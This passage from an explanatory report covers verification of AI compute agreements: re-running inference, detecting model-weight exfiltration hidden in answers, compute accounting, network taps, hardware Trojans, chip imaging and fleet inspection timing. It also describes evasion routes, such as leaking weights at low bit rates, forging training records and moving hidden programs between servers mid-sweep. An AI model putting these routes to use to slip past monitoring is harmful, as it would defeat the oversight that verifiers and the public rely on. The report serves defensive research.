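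In the tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method could detect almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether someone had replaced the declared model with a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. A second method compares the model's internal values and needs only two tokens. But it doesn't show how the operator chose the words, because an operator could write any text and then calculate the matching values.

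Tolerating differences between honest runs makes the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted honest runs of one 30-billion-parameter model from both A100 and H200 chips, the runs differed enough that the test could not easily detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Such a small change would hardly matter for a treaty, but a verifier that accepts many kinds of hardware will miss some other small departures.

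The alternative is to remove the differences. The online post *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes tests of dozens of set-ups in which results were nearly always identical to the last bit when the settings stayed the same. If the operator records settings such as how many requests it processed together, a verifier with the same hardware could demand an exact match. On different hardware, rounding hides some changes, such as a different order of addition, but the verifier can still detect a different model, input or compression method.

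Cryptographic proofs could in principle make re-running unnecessary, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

Operators have a reason of their own to adopt re-running, because it could reveal faults like one Anthropic disclosed, which had worsened its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed. Karvonen and colleagues have released their method for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Customers can already use the method to spot-check providers of openly available models.

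### Data hidden in permitted answers

If a verifier tolerates small differences when re-running work, a dishonest operator or an intruder who controls a server can hide data in ordinary answers, including the model itself. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated that their test reduced this hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, for a 30-billion-parameter model and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

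A larger site would leak faster. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, and the sender controlled every answer, the leak would reach 40 megabits a second. A terabyte would then take less than three days. The two estimates use the same leak per token but different amounts of text. Cankaya and colleagues describe theirs as a worst case, but it suggests that a large operator would need re-runs that match exactly, not just within a small tolerance.

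Continuous checking also makes false alarms more likely, because every new answer is another chance for one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a running total of evidence, similar in principle to the one Kimpson and colleagues used for power meters. The verifier can check this total after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. In tests on four models, the method quickly detected every sender that ignored the agreed seed. Some senders that took the seed into account and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 answers. Stealing a large model at that rate would be slow, but a sender could still leak a password or a short message.

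### Invented training records

A successful re-run shows that the declared training leads to the declared result. The verifier also needs to know that the operator couldn't have produced the record any other way. An operator might combine pieces of several runs into one false history, or supply code that only appears to train a model. Random re-runs would rarely check the few points where the pieces join, so the verifier also needs tests that take little enough compute to apply to the whole record.

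Baker and colleagues list a number of such tests:

- The starting weights and the order of the training data should be verifiably random, which prevents the operator from arranging the data to reach a chosen result.
- Each saved version of the model should do especially well on the data it saw most recently, because models memorise recent data best.
- The weights should not jump abruptly from one saved version to the next.
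- Performance should improve with computing roughly as known trends predict.
- The code should have the normal structure of a training program, with each update calculated from the model's errors on a batch of data.

It isn't known whether these tests together would rule out every false record, and researchers have done only a few experiments. Reinforcement learning is particularly difficult because the model generates part of its training data as it learns, so nobody can fix a random order in advance.

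### Compute accounting

An operator could pass all these checks and still leave a job out of its declaration. Compute accounting checks for omissions by comparing the time the chips ran with the time the declared jobs needed. Scher and Thiergart describe the argument that if the declared jobs account for nearly all the running time, too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

The verifier can count active chip-hours with fairly simple meters. Working out how many hours the declared jobs needed is harder:

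*hours explained* = *declared operations* / (*peak operations per hour* × *utilisation*)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and large training runs commonly reach about 50%. If an honest operator keeps 10,000 chips busy all month at 40% utilisation but the verifier assumes 50%, the declared jobs will appear to account for only 80% of the hours, as if 2,000 chips had been doing something else. The opposite mistake is worse for the verifier, because if it assumes 40% and the operator has secretly reached 50%, the operator can finish its declared work early and use a fifth of the fleet's time for an undeclared job.

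Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high utilisation and, if necessary, help honest operators reach it. Timing the re-runs on similar chips and measuring power would also improve the estimate. The verifier must make sure that the operator hasn't padded its declaration with duplicate jobs or calculations it never performed.

Suppose all of this reduces the uncertainty to 5%. In 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The verifier can't account for 360,000 of them, which is the output of 500 chips for the whole month. If the chips are H100s that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 40% of the peak speed that Shavit gives, the hidden work could amount to:

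360,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ operations

By Shavit's figures, that is more than the training of GPT-3 took (3.1 × 10²³) and nearly as much as that of Chinchilla (5.8 × 10²³), an influential Google DeepMind model from 2022. One month of hidden work on this fleet is about half the strictest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared (10²⁴) and about 1/2,000 of the loosest (10²⁷). The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if the uncertainty stayed at 5%:

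| Fleet | Chips' worth of unexplained work | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 58 days | about 160 years |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 6 days | about 16 years |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 14 hours | 19 months |

Hidden work might take half as long in a simpler number format. An error of 5% would be acceptable under the loosest limit for all but the largest fleets, unless several operators pooled their unexplained hours. It would be much too large under the strictest limit. To keep a year of hidden work on 10,000 chips below 10²⁴ operations, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the fleet's time.

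### What leaves the trusted cluster

A re-run needs the operator's code, data and often its model, none of which the operator wants inspectors to see. Baker and colleagues' design therefore divides control of the trusted cluster. The verifier provides the computers and protects them from tampering, so that the operator can't falsify the results. The operator controls what leaves the room by blocking unapproved cables and radio signals, supervising the staff and making sure that nobody carries out a storage device.

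The result of a test can be a simple pass or fail, which is one bit of information. Inspectors couldn't reconstruct a 1-terabyte model, which contains 8 trillion bits, from a thousand such results. A single bit can still reveal a secret if someone picks the question for that purpose, for instance by asking whether a certain company's name appears in a customer's prompts. The operator therefore benefits from knowing the tests in advance, because it can work out some of the expected results and check that nothing else leaves the room. This protection is weaker when the verifier has to keep its questions secret, as it might in a safety test.

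Choosing chips for the cluster is also difficult. Exact re-runs require the same model of chip that the operator uses, and a government may not trust a chip from a rival country. The operator could convert its code to run on the verifier's own chips, but that would bring back rounding differences. The verifier could also imitate the operator's chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would work only for tiny samples. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

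Cankaya and colleagues propose a tap that sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the full data. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data for a re-run in a protected facility. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes get through. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

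The verifier cannot compute a message from its hash, but it could guess short messages and check whether their hashes match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could find almost any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Combining about 100 network messages into each hash would prevent this.

The device also removes hidden signals from the traffic. It replaces freely chosen values in the message headers with random numbers that both sides help generate, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information. An operator could still signal by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day in the example of 200,000 GPUs. Data hidden in the answers remains by far the largest leak.

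So far this device is only a design. Most of its parts already exist, and Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses dozens of similar taps to record the exact time of trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Showing that nothing else ran

Network taps and re-runs can provide good evidence that the declared program ran, but according to Baker and colleagues, no one yet knows how to show from captured traffic that only the declared program ran.

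Matching the recordings to the declared work is difficult partly because the operator declares code that people can read, while the tap records kernels and long streams of numbers. The verifier could predict the traffic from the declared code and compare the prediction with the recordings, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. Disguised model weights would be a problem for both methods, as they are for on-chip job certificates. The verifier also has only random fragments of the traffic, and none from links without a tap.

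A tap at the site boundary avoids this analysis, but it covers only what leaves the site. It could make removing a secretly trained model's weights very slow, but the operator could still train the model, use it inside the data centre and send out a short answer. To limit that, the verifier still needs compute accounting, which has a margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler use of the network that doesn't require the verifier to interpret any traffic. The chips would work in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 200 bytes per token, the figures Cankaya and colleagues use, a group would need about 50 megabytes a second to send its answers. Exchanging a terabyte of training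 updates at that speed would take more than five hours, and the chips would have to do this at every step. The limit would also prevent permitted training across groups, so it suits sites that only serve models. It may also become less effective as methods for training across many sites improve.

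## Looking for tampered chips and boards

A signed firmware report may be unreliable if someone has altered the chip's circuits, because the altered circuits could be the ones that measure the firmware and sign the result. A power meter outside the chip would still work, but finding the alteration requires examining the hardware itself. Inspectors check boards for added or swapped parts, and chips for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to the circuits during design or manufacture. Researchers built nearly all the published examples of hardware Trojans to study the problem.

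### Where an alteration could enter

An accelerator passes through many companies before it reaches a rack, and each has different opportunities to alter it.

| Stage | What someone could alter | Whom the verifier must trust if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The plans, including circuit blocks from other companies | The designer and its suppliers |
| Fabrication | The layout files, or the masks that print the circuits onto silicon | The foundry, and anyone who handles the files on the way there |
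| Packaging | The pieces of silicon in the package, such as a memory stack | The packaging company |
| Board assembly | Components on the board and the firmware they hold | The board maker and its subcontractors |
| Shipping | Any part, or the whole server | Carriers, warehouses and resellers |
| Servicing | Replacement parts, and whatever a technician can reach | The operator's staff and repair firms |

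*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from NIST, the US standards institute, concludes that a Trojan can enter a chip's circuits only before packaging. Someone with later access can still add a part to the board, substitute a whole chip or install different firmware. The paper rates the threat from 0 to 10, though the scores only rank the cases. The threat is 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines circuit blocks from several sources) all conspire, 8 if only the designer and integrator do, and 6 if only the manufacturer and integrator do.

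The designer ranks highest because a good Trojan stays dormant until a very rare combination of inputs occurs, and the designer knows which combinations are rare. A foundry has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to notice. Ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger a dormant Trojan. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

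A distrusted designer is also the hardest case for a physical examination. Inspectors can look for a foundry's alterations by comparing the chip with its plans, but a Trojan that the designer put into the plans produces no mismatch. The verifier then has to show that the plans themselves are harmless, as Baker and colleagues point out. They add that a designer could mislead inspectors by publishing the plans of a decoy security module with no real control over the rest of the chip, or by understating the chip's speed, which would leave room in compute accounting for undeclared work. The verifier could detect a false speed by comparing the chip with known ones.

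Whether inspectors suspect a chip's designer depends on which country they represent. American inspectors checking Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre would mainly worry about tampering after the chips left the factory. Chinese inspectors would have reason to distrust Nvidia's design plans, just as they would its attestation service. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei-designed chips.

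### Board inspection and the 2018 dispute

Boards are easier to inspect than chips because their parts are much larger. An inspector photographs both sides of the board and compares the photographs with the parts list and a reference board. X-rays can show components that sit under a chip or between the layers of the board. Commercial X-ray scanners can typically distinguish details of 0.3 to 1 micrometre (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*), which is much finer than the copper tracks on a circuit board, usually around 100 micrometres wide.

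Interpreting the differences takes more effort because manufacturers change suppliers and revise their boards, so an unfamiliar part may be an innocent substitute. If the reference board contains the same implant as all the others, only a comparison with the original design files would reveal it. An implant inside the casing of a legitimate part would look normal in a photograph, and perhaps in an X-ray.

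The best-known allegation of hardware tampering remains unproven. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for subcontractors to add tiny chips to Super Micro server boards. According to the article, the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and the implants were connected to the management controller.

Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story, and American and British cybersecurity officials said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Investigators hired by Super Micro tested samples of its current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

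Tests on samples could not fully settle whether the allegation was true. If someone had altered only the boards going to a few chosen customers, a sample from elsewhere would have contained none of them. But one altered board with a documented history would have been strong evidence for the allegation.

### Taking a chip apart

To look for a Trojan inside a chip, a laboratory compares the actual circuits with the plans. A full examination has these steps:

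1. The verifier picks a chip at random from the operator's list, checks its signed identity and keeps it in view on the way to the laboratory.
2. Technicians open the package and separate the processor from the memory stacks.
3. They polish or etch away the chip one layer at a time. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers.
4. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer in many small images, which software joins together.
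5. Software recognises the components in the images and traces the wires between them. This is called circuit extraction, and it produces a list of all the components and their connections.
6. The verifier compares the images with the claimed layout, and the extracted circuit with the source design, the code in which engineers describe what the chip should do.

Chip makers already use microscopy and circuit extraction to investigate faults and patent disputes. Matching a scanned layout to the source design is less mature, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem. The verifier could instead rerun the designer's software to turn the source into a layout, but doing this for a modern design can require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may produce a slightly different layout each time.

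Examining a chip with an electron microscope destroys it. Electrons hardly penetrate the material, so the microscope can photograph only the surface, and technicians have to remove each layer to reach the next, as Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. A good result therefore applies only to the destroyed chip, and the verifier's conclusions about the chips still in use are statistical inferences.

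To save time, the laboratory could examine only the most important part of the chip, such as the security module that signs firmware reports. That would suit a verifier who relies on those reports, but a Trojan elsewhere on the chip could still interfere with the module.

### A trial with planted changes

The best public evidence on how well such comparisons work comes from a trial that Puschner and colleagues published in 2023. They photographed four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). A red team altered the layout files, which creates the same mismatch as altering the silicon, and a blue team had to find where the files and the images disagreed.

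Some of the changes replaced standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers use to build most of a digital chip. Each cell does a simple job, such as comparing two bits. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these replacements with a new method. Like the earlier method, it works from the back of the chip, which avoids removing every metal layer. It compares the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and flags a cell if they match another type of cell better than the type in the plans.

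| Generation | Changes planted | Found in 2023 | False positives in 2023 | Found by the new method | False positives with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

A false positive is an unaltered cell that the software flags and a person must then check. A few hundred per chip is manageable. The 5,000 false positives at 65 nm occurred because bright flaws in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together.

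Finding all 24 changes is a good result, but the samples are small. A method that catches only 61% of changes would find six out of six about one time in twenty. Dorschel and colleagues also developed their method on a public dataset whose difficulties were already known, and the red team did not choose the replacements that would be hardest to see.

Dorschel and colleagues therefore looked for cells that do different things but look the same. They found five such pairs in the 28 nm library, one each in the 90 and 40 nm libraries, and a nearly identical pair at 65 nm. In most pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. For example, one cell outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ, and the other outputs a 1 when they match. The researchers call these pairs invisible inversions.

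To see how much damage such a swap could do, the researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, was enough to give every program full privileges. A program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers never manufactured the altered processor, and this crude version would be exposed as soon as an ordinary program succeeded at something forbidden. A Trojan that activates only when triggered would need more swaps.

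Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells themselves look alike. Some techniques can reveal differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and hard to apply across a whole chip. Designing the chip without the troublesome cells is much cheaper. When the researchers excluded all nine types from the 28 nm design, the chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

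That remedy comes too late for accelerators already in use. They are also harder to examine than anything in the trial, because an H100 is made on a 4-nanometre-class process, several generations beyond 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as features shrink, though they base this on only one chip from each of four generations.

### Imaging without destroying the chip

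X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle a laboratory could examine it and return it to service. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland have produced three-dimensional X-ray images of a commercial chip with details as small as 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. However, they first cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, which destroys the chip, as etching does. With a related method, they imaged a chip made with a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres without cutting out a sample.

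Both methods are slow and need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, from the same research group, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such imaging lacks the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. They hope to speed it up by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips.

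Fonseca and colleagues built a smaller instrument at NIST from a modified electron microscope. It took just over ten hours to image an area of roughly 25 by 10 micrometres on an old 130-nanometre chip, at a resolution of 75–80 nanometres. The processor in an H100 has more than three million times that area and far smaller features. The researchers also had to thin the chip to a few micrometres of circuitry on a thin layer of silicon, so it could not have gone back into a server. They write that the industry has no great options in its own laboratories for fast, non-destructive imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

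Infrared imaging is a rougher check. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph some chips from behind while they are still on the board. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, proposes this because other methods either examine a different chip from the one in use or require sending the chip to a remote facility, which means many strangers handle it. Infrared images are too coarse to show individual transistors, so they might reveal a large added block of circuitry or the wrong chip, but not two swapped cells.

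### Checking the plans

If the verifier distrusts the designer, perfect images are not enough, and someone also has to search the design plans for a Trojan. The designer must first disclose those plans, at least for the security module. Baker and colleagues suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design can behave only as specified, but it takes a lot of expert labour and is difficult to apply to anything as complex as a whole accelerator.

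AI may reduce the work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. An automated system based on language models analyzed one module, which receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The system listed what needed protecting, described how an attacker might proceed and wrote tests, which the researchers ran in a simulator. The module forwarded 30 of the 31 test commands to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining command went to an address that no part of the accelerator uses.

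The missing check is an ordinary weakness, and it may not matter if other parts of a finished chip filter the commands. Nobody had hidden a Trojan in the module, so the experiment gives no detection rate for deliberate changes. Hasan and colleagues also warn that language models make mistakes and that engineers have to confirm the models' findings by simulation or proof. An accelerator has many such modules, and a malicious designer would try to disguise a backdoor as a reasonable engineering choice.

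Designers who want to keep Trojans out also have trouble. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers between them, tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process against later tampering. Three attackers tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

A verifier that can't determine whether the plans are safe can avoid relying on the chip by using its own sensors and re-running declared work on its own computers. Baker and colleagues suggest buying those computers from suppliers the verifier trusts, or running the same calculation on devices from several suppliers. A Trojan in one supplier's device would then make the results differ, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

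### How many chips to examine

Since a full examination destroys the chip, the verifier wants to examine as few as possible. Suppose a share *f* of the fleet carries an alteration. As with checks on declared records, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include no altered one is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that must fall to 5%:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

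For small shares this is about 3/*f*, as long as the sample is a small part of the fleet. At $30,000 per accelerator, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the cost in destroyed chips rises quickly:

| Altered chips | Chips to examine | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| A single chip among 100,000 | 95,000 | $2.9 billion |

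The last row needs a different calculation because the sample is most of the fleet. If only one chip is altered, its chance of being in the sample equals the sample's share of the fleet, so the verifier has to destroy 95% of the chips to have a 95% chance of including it.

The formula assumes that the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it does so only half the time, *f* becomes *f*/2, and the sample needed when 1% of chips are altered grows from 299 to 598. If the altered cells look identical to the original ones under the microscope, no sample is large enough to detect the alteration.

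Sampling works well against alterations that affect many chips. A change to a mask appears on every chip printed with it, so inspecting a few chips from each production batch is enough. Sampling also works fairly well against large-scale hidden computing that depends on altered chips. If an operator needs 2,000 altered accelerators in a fleet of 100,000, or 2%, inspecting 149 accelerators at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

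Destructive sampling works badly against targeted tampering. To steal a password or leak data from a server, an attacker may need to alter only one network card or management controller. The verifier is unlikely to find the altered part by destroying as many samples as it can afford. It has to rely on weaker checks that it can apply to every machine, such as photographing and X-raying the boards, or on sensors outside the machines.

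The verifier can make targeting harder by choosing at random where each device goes. Suppose the two sides buy 20 identical servers for a trusted cluster, take five apart and use the rest. If a supplier had tampered with ten of the 20, the chance that all five dismantled servers were unaltered would be 1.6%. A supplier that altered a single server would escape detection 75% of the time, but it couldn't know in advance whether that server would go to the cluster or the laboratory.

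Inspectors must choose which chips to sample, without telling the operator in advance. With a day's notice, the operator can replace those chips. Inspectors should therefore name the serial numbers on arrival and watch as staff remove the chips.

### Seals, enclosures and cameras

A physical examination shows a machine's condition on a single day. Huang calls this the problem of "time of check versus time of use". The verifier needs to know who handled the machine before the examination and whether anyone has opened it since.

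The chip industry is working on traceability, a record of where each chip was made and who has handled it. NIST (2026) reports that this was the industry's top goal for both the following year and 2028–2029 at an April 2025 workshop attended by companies such as AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Such records would help a verifier take samples from every factory and batch, but they would be weaker evidence about a company that keeps its own part of the record.

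After examining a machine, inspectors can put seals on it. A good seal carries a random pattern, such as glitter in hardened resin, that is very hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern and checks it against the photo on the next visit. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, but if it is broken or its pattern has changed, inspectors treat the machine as unchecked and examine it again.

The whole server needs an enclosure with no unsealed way in, because a seal on the lid is of little use if someone can get in through the back. The security devices that banks use to protect cryptographic keys have a mesh of fine wires in their walls. Drilling through the mesh breaks a circuit, which makes the device erase its secret key, so it can no longer prove that it is intact.

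Servers are harder to enclose. A server with eight H100s gives off up to about ten kilowatts of heat, so it needs large openings for air or pipes for coolant. It also needs holes for power and network cables. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

Repairs are another difficulty. If 5% of the accelerators in a fleet of 10,000 failed each year, staff would have to open a sealed server about ten times a week. An inspector could attend each repair, which is expensive, or the site could keep a sealed stock of spare parts that inspectors have already checked. The faulty parts should go into sealed storage so that inspectors can account for them and send some for destructive examination at no extra cost.

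Between inspectors' visits, cameras can record who opened which rack and whether anyone connected new cables, from positions where they don't capture screens or documents. An operator could try to send the verifier an old recording, so each camera should timestamp and digitally sign its images and have a sealed housing. A camera in the aisle can't show what a technician is doing inside a server, but inspectors can use its footage to decide which server to examine next.

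After an inspection, seals and cameras can reveal only later physical tampering. Someone with remote access can install new firmware without touching the machine, so even a server with an intact seal has to keep producing fresh firmware reports.

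## How long a fleet-wide sweep takes

The checks in a sweep take very different amounts of time. A chip can sign a firmware report almost at once, an inspector needs perhaps half an hour to look inside a server, and a laboratory may need years to image a whole processor. The total time matters because early findings go out of date while inspectors are still working, and because the operator loses money whenever its accelerators are idle.

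### A timetable for 100,000 accelerators

Take a fleet of 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 eight-chip servers. Inspectors open each server, compare its serial numbers with the declaration, photograph the boards and seal the case. If this takes 30 minutes per server and 20 teams work 16 hours a day, the hands-on work takes:

(12,500 × 0.5 hours) / (20 × 16 hours a day) ≈ 19.5 days

With two people in each team and two shifts a day, the sweep needs 80 inspectors, not counting replacements for days off.

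The other stages are harder to time. Meta (2024), which runs dozens of AI training clusters, reports that low-level software often takes hours to install and configure. The table assumes four hours for reinstallation. Most of its other inputs are also assumptions, chosen to show which stages matter.

| Stage | Time for this fleet | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, travel and entry | 2 days | Assumption |
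| Comparing the declared list with the maker's sales records | 1 day | Assumption |
| Remote attestation | A few hours of the same day | Assumes 1 minute per server, 100 servers at a time |
| Hands-on inspection | 20 days | Assumes 30 minutes per server |
| Wiping, reinstalling and restarting | Alongside the inspection | Assumes 4 hours per server |
| Fitting a power meter to each of 125 rows of servers | 2 days, alongside the inspection | Assumes 4 hours per meter and 20 extra crews |
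| Settling disputed results | 7 days | Assumes that 1% of servers need 16 team-hours each |
| Laboratory imaging | Weeks to years | Calculated below |

Without the imaging, the sweep takes about 30 days from first notice to final finding, and the hands-on work takes two-thirds of that. Adding a current probe on every chip, at five minutes per probe, would increase the time per server from 30 minutes to 70, and the inspection would last 46 days.

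Even an honest operator should expect some disputes. Meta (2025) reports that about one device in a thousand suffers from silent data corruption, meaning it sometimes miscalculates without producing an error message. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would contain about 100 such chips, in roughly 0.8% of its servers. If one fails when the verifier re-runs its work, inspectors need time to establish that the chip is faulty and that nobody falsified the record.

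The length of the hands-on stage depends on a few inputs:

| Change to the example | Hands-on inspection |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 days |
| 15 minutes per server | 9.8 days |
| 60 minutes per server | 39 days |
| 60 teams | 6.5 days |
| One 8-hour shift a day | 39 days |
| Work around the clock | 13 days |
| A random sample of 299 servers | Half a day |

If 1% of the servers are altered, that sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspecting every server makes sense mainly when a single altered machine would matter, or when the sweep also has to wipe and reinstall everything.

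These times assume that the teams are already on site. A fleet spread over ten sites would need either two teams at each site or extra days for travel, and travelling teams would give the later sites plenty of warning.

### How quickly operators test their own fleets

Large operators already test whole fleets for silent data corruption, so their measured times can be compared with the example. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes two systems that Meta used on millions of machines.

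The first, Fleetscanner, tests a machine when it is already out of production for an upgrade or repair. By 2022 it had run about 68 million tests totaling 4 billion seconds, or roughly a minute each. It still took five to six months to cover nearly the whole fleet, because it had to wait for each machine to be taken out of production.

The second system, Ripple, runs tests alongside ordinary workloads. Its tests last about 40 milliseconds on average, and it ran about 2.5 billion of them a month. Dixit and colleagues compared the two systems on one family of processor defects. Within 15 days, Ripple found 70% of the faults that either system could detect, while Fleetscanner took about six months to find the same 70%. By 2025, Meta had shortened Fleetscanner's full cycle to 45–60 days.

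Fleetscanner therefore spent most of its time waiting for scheduled maintenance rather than testing. Inspectors who did the same would cause little disruption, but they might need months for one sweep. The operator would also know which servers were due next and could prepare them for inspection.

Google limits the disruption by testing only a few machines per cluster at any time, according to *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021). When a machine runs SiliFuzz, one of several testing tools, it sets aside four processor cores for up to two minutes and carries on with its other work.

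Stopping the servers allows much faster testing. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics*, the shortest set of fault tests takes under 2.5 seconds on a server with eight Hopper chips, and the longest takes under 2.25 hours. If the operator withdrew 5% of the example fleet at a time, it could run the longest set on every server in 45 hours, plus the time to move jobs off the machines and back. However, these tests are for finding broken parts. According to NVIDIA's *Diagnostics*, they run inside the software already installed on the server, so someone who controls that software might be able to falsify the results.

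Even thorough testing can miss defective machines. In one large fleet, a few days of testing before servers went into service caught only 12% of the machines that eventually proved defective, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025). The operator's later tests caught another 29%. These defects were accidental, and a deliberate alteration could be harder to find because its designer would try to evade the known tests.

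### What can move during a rolling sweep

In a rolling sweep, inspectors take a few servers out of use at a time while the rest keep working. Meta maintains its fleet this way, using "maintenance trains" that withdraw small groups of servers in turn. It says that upgrading a whole cluster at once would be "operationally infeasible" in an environment as large and varied as its own. Servers in the same cluster can therefore briefly run different versions of low-level software.

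That is acceptable for an upgrade, but it makes evasion possible during an inspection. A hidden program could stay on an unchecked server until day 19, then copy itself to one that inspectors had cleared on day 2. Staff could likewise move an altered board into a server that had already been cleared. Even without evasion, the average finding is about ten days old when the hands-on work ends.

The verifier can respond by isolating the checked servers, shutting down the whole fleet or making repeated passes.

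Inspectors can isolate checked servers from unchecked ones by sweeping one hall at a time. Suppose the example fleet occupies 20 halls of 625 servers each. Each day, inspectors disconnect and shut down one hall, inspect it in about 16 hours, have its software reinstalled overnight, and reconnect it only to halls that have already passed. Cameras and seals at the doors show whether anyone has brought in hardware from an unchecked hall. The sweep takes 20 days, during which no training run can use both checked and unchecked halls. Checked halls also need their own clean storage, because a hidden program could spread through storage shared with unchecked halls.

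Shutting down every server at once stops a hidden program from copying itself between them. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could confirm a shutdown using cameras or the site's power draw. Chips stacked on a table instead of mounted in racks would be even easier to check. Other important computing in the same building might have to stop too, so they recommend keeping AI chips separate. Before restarting the servers, staff should rebuild the storage and the machines that distribute software, or the servers may load the hidden program again.

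If one pass has a 50% chance of finding a program that keeps moving, five independent passes reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%. But repeating a test doesn't help if it can't detect the problem. In Dixit and colleagues' comparison, Ripple couldn't detect 23% of the faults, and Fleetscanner couldn't detect a different 7%. A second pass is therefore more useful if it uses a different method. Waiting between passes can also help. Meta ran the same calculation on one processor every day for six months before the processor gave a wrong answer.

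These options differ greatly in cost. Rental prices vary by chip and contract, so the figures below assume $3 per accelerator per hour. At that price, idling 100,000 accelerators costs $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day.

| Method | Time each accelerator is idle | Lost rental income |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling sweep, inspection only | 30 minutes | $150,000 |
| Rolling sweep with reinstallation | 4.5 hours | $1.35 million |
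| One isolated hall a day | 24 hours | $7.2 million |
| Whole fleet off, 200 teams | 47 hours | $14 million |
| Whole fleet off, 20 teams | 469 hours | $141 million |

A full shutdown with 20 teams costs about 100 times as much as a rolling sweep with reinstallation. Using more inspectors removes most of that cost, so a verifier that wants a shutdown should bring as many teams as can fit in the aisles. The work takes 6,250 team-hours, which 20 teams would finish in 20 days and 200 teams in two. Total wages should be similar, though someone has to recruit and train ten times as many people.

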